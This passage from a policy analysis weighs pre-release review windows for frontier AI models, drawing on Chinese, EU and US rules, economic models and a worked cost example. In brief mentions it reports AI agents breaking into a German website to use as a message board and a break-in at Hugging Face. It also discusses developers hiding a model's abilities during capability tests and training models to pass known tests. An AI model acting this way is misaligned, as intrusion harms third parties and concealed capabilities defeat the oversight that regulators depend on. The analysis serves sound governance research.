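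How long a voluntary delay lasts also depends on competitors. Amodei wrote that he hoped the example would push others to act, and he asked for a law requiring companies to hold back dangerous models. He favours pausing training or deployment until safeguards catch up, rather than limiting computing power, because a company could shorten such a pause by making its models safer.

### Registration before launch in China

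WilmerHale's lawyers noted that the American order is much less prescriptive than the rules in China and the European Union. China has required review since 15 August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. Before launching a public service able to influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures exempt research and tools that a company uses only internally.

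The company tests its own model first, and officials then run their own tests. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from threats to the political system to discrimination and the leaking of personal data. At least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of the ones it ought to answer. The last rule limits excessive caution, and American reviewers have not publicly set a limit of this kind.

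China's Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. A product that only calls an already registered model goes through a simpler local procedure. Many Chinese products have therefore reached the public despite the requirement, but the count doesn't show how many companies gave up or how many would have launched without it.

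Waiting times are harder to establish because the official lists include the services that passed but not the dates companies applied. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later and about two weeks after the measures took effect. This is only a rough guide to the length of a review, because Baidu spent some of that time improving an early product and the rules were not final for most of it.

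Foreign products have waited longer. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024, but a year later iPhone owners in mainland China still did not have them, because Apple needed a local partner and regulatory clearance there. The two countries were also in trade disputes during this period, so safety testing was probably not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the main one.

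China's experience provides little evidence on whether review catches dangerous capabilities, because its tests focus mostly on the content of chatbots' answers to the public. A model could pass them all and still be very good at breaking into computers.

### Pre-market duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for systems with high-risk uses. Neither set of rules requires the Commission to approve a frontier model before release.

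Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Unlike the NSA's benchmark, the threshold is public and a company can calculate in advance whether a model will meet it, but it measures computing power rather than what the model can do. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by ordering a model off the market.

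The EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. Before selling such a system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements for data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Most providers will do this themselves, as they do with a data protection impact assessment. An independent body will assess some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need outside certification.

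These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a new law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The Act's main pre-market check has never operated, so any figure for what it costs or prevents is a forecast. Data protection law caused the chatbot delays that European users have already experienced.

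### Bills before the US Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026. Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison by the publication Transformer.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, co-sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan quotes Trahan's argument that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".
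- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

Only the MONITOR Act would change the American system to require government approval before a model's release, as Congress did for new chemicals in 2016. The other two would let the government stop a release without making every developer wait for permission, so the regulator would have to act in time.

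The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, developers could challenge it in court, and Congress could override it. Those safeguards would have applied to the controls on Fable 5, which took effect immediately, before anyone had checked whether weaker models could do the same thing.

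## How could a review window for advanced AI limit both harm and evasion?

The bills before Congress would let a regulator block a dangerous model, but how well that power works depends on the review's length and scope. A longer review gives officials more time to find flaws, but it also burdens developers and their users more, which makes avoiding it more attractive. Since 2023 economists have modelled parts of this tradeoff. Their advice differs mainly because they assume different things about how people discover that a technology is dangerous and whether anyone can undo its release.

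### Waiting for evidence or learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove disastrous. If the disaster comes, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage they do rises with the technology's power. An industry should switch only when

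extra output now > chance that disaster strikes now × chance of being unable to switch back × long-run loss if stuck

Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best plan is for industries with little potential for harm to adopt first and for the others to follow. In the paper's example, society initially sees a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, it would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to abandon it. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because it increases the damage a disaster would do and makes the distant gains so large that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

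In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The two suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which industries with low potential for harm choose freely whether to adopt and the rest must wait until a set date.

The forty-year figure is no guide to how long a review window should be, because nobody in the model tests anything and evidence arrives only as time passes. At the assumed rate, 30 days without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one from 20% to 19.93%, and 20 years without one lowers it to about 8%. A review of a few weeks is therefore worthwhile only if testers learn far faster than they would by waiting.

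Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm comes to light only when people use the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful technology also does damage of 3, and the second of two periods counts for 90% as much as the first.

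| Can society undo the release? | Immediate full release is best if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| Yes, and use reveals the harm | 49% |
| No, though use reveals the harm | 21% |
| Nobody learns anything | 33% |

When society can stop, using the technology is a quick way to find out whether it should. When it can't, a cautious start is better. At a 30% chance of harm, the best first step would be to release the technology at about 59% of full scale. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the threshold for reversible release where its own payoffs require a plus. The 49% uses the plus.)

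Each assumption about learning fits some dangers better than others. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model writes working attack code, but not whether chatbots will sap students' motivation over several years, one of Gans's examples. Some releases are also easier to reverse than others. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on the day the government restricted it, but no developer can recall a model whose files the public has downloaded. The case for a review window is strongest when laboratory tests can find the danger and nobody could undo the harm.

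### Why economists doubt that liability is enough

If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to test carefully even without review. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that this full liability works when developers and society agree about the risks, but not when developers are more optimistic than society.

Suppose a release would earn $2 billion and might cause $100 billion of harm. The developer puts the chance of harm at 1% and so expects to pay $1 billion in damages. Society puts it at 5% and expects to lose $5 billion. The developer releases the model in good faith despite the threat of a lawsuit. A tax in advance could correct for the difference, but only if the regulator knew the developer's true estimate, and developers would overstate the risk to pay less tax.

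Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose two stages. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise, it caps the number of users for a trial period, then uses the results to decide whether to allow wide release or order a withdrawal. The regulator sets a higher cap when it can learn more from the trial and a lower one when the trial could do more damage. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing such a trial voluntarily.

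Their result depends on an assumption that favours regulators. They measure welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so the model assumes the regulator's view of the risk is right. If the optimistic developer is right instead, the same rule delays the technology wrongly. The model also has a single developer, no fixed cost of running a trial and no way to evade the cap. In the first version, from 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that cheap mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. The advice changed with the details of the model, but the recommended policy in both versions includes mandatory testing.

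A company with $50 billion of assets can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so it has reason to ignore half of it. Chen and colleagues modeled liability for AI products and found that a well-designed liability rule can handle ordinary accidents, but rules that directly limit extreme risks can do better than liability.

### How far the drug model carries over

Proposals for approval before release are usually modeled on the FDA, and Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* raises the comparison in its title. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their work, calls for serious consideration of an approval regime for frontier models and lists groundwork that governments should pursue before applying one.

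Several features of drug approval suit AI well because, as with drugs, buyers can't judge the product for themselves and the developer knows more than the regulator. Required testing would also tie a refusal to evidence. When officials restricted Fable 5, nobody outside the government had seen evidence for the decision.

Drug review is a worse fit for AI in three ways. A drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, while a model has many uses and its developer changes it often. Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, but a model can harm people who have never used it when others try to get around its safeguards. Clinical trials detect fairly common side effects, but a trial with 20,000 ordinary users has only about a 2% chance of seeing a dangerous failure that occurs once in a million users. Expert attackers can search for such failures far more efficiently, so AI review has to depend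 on them much more than drug review does.

### The case for acting after release

The main alternative to a review window is to let developers sell their models, but require them to report what goes wrong and hold them responsible for harm. California chose reporting in a 2025 law, SB 53. Developers design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and state bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out such laws, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

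This approach has much in its favour. Reviewers can't foresee most uses of a general-purpose model. Users get the model without delay, so developers have no waiting period to avoid. Some of the evidence on medical devices favours liability, since manufacturers improved safety after deregulation removed their protection from lawsuits. Officials can order the withdrawal of a hosted model in a day, much faster than Vioxx left the market.

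But device injuries are limited in size and a court can usually tell whose device caused them, while a victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model wrote the code. Compulsory insurance, which Rogers suggested for small device makers, would also be harder to arrange for AI. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

Monitoring also depends on what companies disclose. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a German website and used it as a message board, and the public learned of it only in September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. California now seems to want more than disclosure. The proposals it unveiled in November include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026,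 *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

A government can also combine the two approaches. A September 2026 draft by Senate negotiators would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so combining the approaches at the federal level could end the state experiments that produce evidence.

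### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and their only purpose is to show how the best window depends on the stakes and on evasion. For each model submitted, compared with having no review,

net value = (1 − share evading) × (chance of a serious flaw × share of flaws caught × harm − daily value × days)

Suppose 2% of models have a serious flaw, and each day of delay costs users and the developer $3 million. Suppose also that review windows of 14, 30 and 90 days catch 50%, 70% and 85% of the flaws in the models reviewed, but that 5%, 15% and 50% of developers evade review under those windows.

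For the 30-day window and a harm of $100 billion, review prevents 2% × 70% × $100 billion, or $1.4 billion, of expected harm. The delay costs 30 × $3 million, or $90 million, so the net benefit is $1.31 billion. If 15% of developers evade review, 85% of that benefit remains, or about $1.11 billion.

| Window | $100 billion harm, no evasion | $100 billion harm, with evasion | $10 billion harm, no evasion | $10 billion harm, with evasion |
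|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $958 million | $910 million | **$58 million** | **$55 million** |
| 30 days | $1,310 million | **$1,114 million** | $50 million | $43 million |
| 90 days | **$1,430 million** | $715 million | −$100 million | −$50 million |

With the larger harm and no evasion, a 90-day window is best. Its extra 60 days over the 30-day window catch 15% more of the flaws, which is worth $300 million per model, and cost $180 million. But if half the developers avoid the 90-day window, it is worse than either shorter one. It beats the 30-day window only if fewer than about 22% of developers avoid it. With the smaller harm, 14 days is best whether or not anyone evades, and 90 days does more harm than good.

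The result depends on the cost of delay. If each day of delay costs $30 million, which may be more realistic for a leading model, the 14-day window is best even when the harm is $100 billion.

The formula treats evaders as a random sample of developers, which they would not be, because a developer that suspects a serious flaw has the most to lose from review. Suppose evaders are still 5%, 15% and 50% of developers under the three windows, but are responsible for 15%, 40% and 80% of the flawed models. With a harm of $100 billion, the windows are then worth about $810 million, $764 million and $205 million, so the shortest one is worth the most.

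The example also counts every flaw that reviewers catch as a harm prevented. In practice, the developer's own tests would have found some of them, and attackers might do the same damage with another company's model. If nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway, the $100 billion case becomes the $10 billion case and the best window falls from 90 days to 14. The example leaves out some benefits of review, too. Developers who expect scrutiny may test more before they submit, as drug companies did after 1962, and a working review may make customers more willing to adopt the technology. The formula also omits false alarms, which would lengthen the delay for safe models.

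### What triggers review, and when it starts

The trigger for a review can depend on the computing power used in training, on what the model can do, or on who built it. The EU's computing threshold is easy to apply, but it will cover the wrong models as developers learn to do more with less computing power. The NSA's benchmark measures a danger directly, but only in cybersecurity. A third option is to examine the company instead of each model. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a bill that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. This would avoid a wait for each model, but up to six months could pass before auditors looked at a new one, and a list of four companies would miss new developers.

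Companies have tried to keep mergers under the reporting threshold, which suggests triggering AI review in two steps. An easy-to-file notice with a low threshold would give developers little reason to stay below it, and the regulator could then use a quick capability test to decide which models need a full review. A developer could still hide a model's abilities during this test, so the regulator would need the power to test again later.

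The starting point of the review window matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The revised FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more powerful successors. That could also happen inside a company before any launch.

Reviewing every internal version would be unworkable because developers change their models constantly. Freezing models during review would also stop the safety research they help with. The regulator could instead require developers to notify it when staff begin using a model above a set capability, and to meet monitoring and containment conditions. The full review would apply only to outside release.

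Whoever decides when a review officially starts can manipulate the date, as agencies can with environmental reviews. An AI review could start on the day the developer submits the model and a standard file, with a few days for the regulator to reject an incomplete file. Publishing the submission date and the official start date would reveal any delay between them.

### How long it lasts, and what happens at the end

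If every new model had to wait 30 days for review, users would get each one 30 days later, but the time between releases would stay the same. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra 56 days apart. Had both waited 30 days, GPT-5.6 would still have been on sale for 56 days before its successor arrived. A model's useful life would get shorter only if rivals outside the review kept releasing without delay.

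A longer window also leaves reviewers with more models to review at once. If four developers each released a model every 56 days, reviewers would have an average of one model under review with a 14-day window, about two with a 30-day window, and more than six with a 90-day window. Rolling review could shorten the wait by letting officials start on early test results and safeguard plans while training continues, but the final model may behave differently from the version they examined first.

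The current American order does not block a release once the 30 days run out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as a formal version of the administration's current approach, because officials in practice approved access to GPT-5.6. The EPA's reviews of new chemicals ran into problems under both defaults. Most chemicals passed without a formal judgement of risk when silence counted as approval, and a long queue formed when the agency had to approve each one.

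A regulator could avoid both problems with a split default, similar to the one Germany plans for its federal agencies. When the window expired, the developer could release the model unless the reviewer had stated in writing which test it failed or which result was missing. Such an objection would extend the window once, by a fixed period. Reviewers might respond by filing vague objections to every model. Requiring them to cite a published criterion would make that harder, and an appeals body could reject objections that didn't. Congress might still prefer to require explicit approval for the most dangerous capabilities, in which case it would have to fund enough reviewers to prevent a queue.

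### Staged release and updates

A review window can allow limited deployment instead of blocking access entirely. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) studied a developer that learns both by deploying more widely and by waiting, and that gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. They prove that capping the scale of deployment at each date, and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in, gives the best guaranteed outcome whatever the developer privately knows. A developer that moves more slowly than the cap allows has a reason for caution, which also protects everyone else. They also show that the regulator would have no reason to abandon the cap later.

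Their developer has no competitors and can't exceed the cap, which makes the policy look easier than it would be. Early-stage users are usually trusted partners, as with GPT-5.6, and are unlikely to attempt the crimes that safeguards have to prevent. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, but an experiment on well-behaved users will reveal little about misuse unless it includes paid attackers.

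Early access is also valuable, and someone has to decide who gets it. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, point out that a delay for everyone barely affects competition between ordinary businesses, but a competitor's early access can affect it. Vague criteria can raise suspicions of favouritism, as they did with the FDA's priority vouchers. Opening each stage to any organisation that meets published security conditions would reduce that risk, though a wider group is also more likely to leak access.

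The rules for updates could undermine the rest of the design. Hayes and colleagues warn that if each new version needs a fresh 30-day review, a company that has written a fix for a security flaw must leave its customers exposed for another month. Exempting updates would let a developer turn a small model into a dangerous one through a series of modest changes. Device law has the same problem with its lighter review for products that resemble old ones.

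A regulator could let developers release security fixes and small changes immediately, as long as they notify it, and require a new review when a model's test scores have risen by a set amount since the last reviewed version. Measuring from that version, not the latest one, stops a developer from avoiding review by splitting a large change into small ones. This rule would not catch a fix that accidentally weakened a safeguard, so the regulator would need to retest some exempt updates at random.

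### Reviewers, fees and published criteria

A short window works only if trained reviewers are ready when the model arrives. User fees paid for many of the extra staff who made FDA reviews faster, and AI developers could easily afford similar fees. At the worked example's $3 million a day, shortening a review by one week would be worth $21 million to the developer and its users.

However, fees make a regulator depend on the companies it reviews. The FDA collects from hundreds of companies, while an AI regulator might rely on four or five, any of which could threaten to go elsewhere. Basing each company's fee on its revenue, regardless of what the regulator decides, would weaken that pressure. The regulator should also avoid the kind of on-time target that led the FDA to bunch approvals just before its deadlines. Even with enough funding, it may struggle to hire quickly, because the people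 who can test frontier models are the ones developers most want to hire.

Private auditors could add review capacity. The White House's "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. Experience with data protection suggests that it matters whom the auditor works for. Snap's own assessments missed the risks to teenagers, while assessors working for the Dutch government got Microsoft to make real changes. If the regulator chose the auditor and the developer only paid, the auditor would have less reason to please the developer.

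Published criteria would help developers prepare, most of all small AI companies, as FDA guidance helped device makers. But a developer can train a model to pass a known test, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass emissions tests. The regulator could publish the capability thresholds, the kinds of evidence and the grounds for refusal, but keep the test questions secret and change them often. Security officials may object that even the thresholds reveal to an enemy what the government fears. That is a reason to withhold some details of cyber and biological tests, but not to hide which companies have to take part or what their duties are.

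### Penalties

Hayes and colleagues note that the American order contains no penalty for a developer that opts out. The penalty a law would need depends on the chance of catching an evader. With the invented figures above, a 30-day wait costs $90 million. Nobody can launch a leading model in secret, so a penalty a little above $90 million would deter a company from skipping review at public launch. Unreported internal use is much easier to hide. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $900 million.

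Better detection would deter evasion at lower cost than a tenfold fine. Resident evaluators, access to logs and protection for staff who report violations raise the chance of discovery. Officials also need to use the penalties they have, which the FDA seldom did with supplement makers. The power to withhold approval of the next product worked well against Volkswagen, and AI developers release new products far more often than carmakers do.

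Very large fines can backfire, because a developer that discovers a violation may hide it. A much smaller penalty for companies that report themselves within a few days would help, if those that stay silent run a real risk of being caught. The FDA's proposed amnesty for supplement makers lacked that risk. Fines also do little to deter a start-up with few assets, for which losing access to customers or computing power would be a greater threat.

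### Open models, foreign rivals and foreign tests

Open models are the hardest case. Economic models that stress irreversibility would have regulators review them first, because no later stage or recall is possible once the files are published. The White House framework exempts them. A regulator could require American developers to submit open models for review before publishing the files, but Chinese companies would keep publishing theirs, and the rule might mainly push customers towards Chinese models. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 reproduced the results that had led the government to restrict Fable 5.

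The case for review is weaker when an open model already provides the same capabilities. It still holds for new capabilities, because defenders can repair their systems before open models catch up. Reviewers could therefore compare each model with the best open one and concentrate on what it adds. They would have to repeat the comparison often, and it would excuse a developer from safeguards whenever a careless competitor had already released the same capabilities openly.

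Foreign developers that sell in the country could face the same review as domestic ones. But users could still turn to foreign websites, much as Brazilian farmers smuggled in soybeans that were legal in a neighboring country. Users would have less reason to do this if the wait for a better domestic model were short.

Several governments may also want to test the same model. If three countries each took 30 days in turn, the developer would wait 90 days, which in the worked example costs $270 million instead of $90 million. Testing at the same time, or accepting each other's results, would cut the wait to 30 days. But if countries accept each other's results, a developer could take its model to the most lenient one first. Regulators could limit this by accepting results only from countries whose testers meet a common standard, and by keeping the right to repeat any test. Countries that wait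 to see how a model behaves elsewhere learn from risks that other people bear, as Americans did during the drug lag. The American cyber benchmark would be the hardest to share because it is classified.
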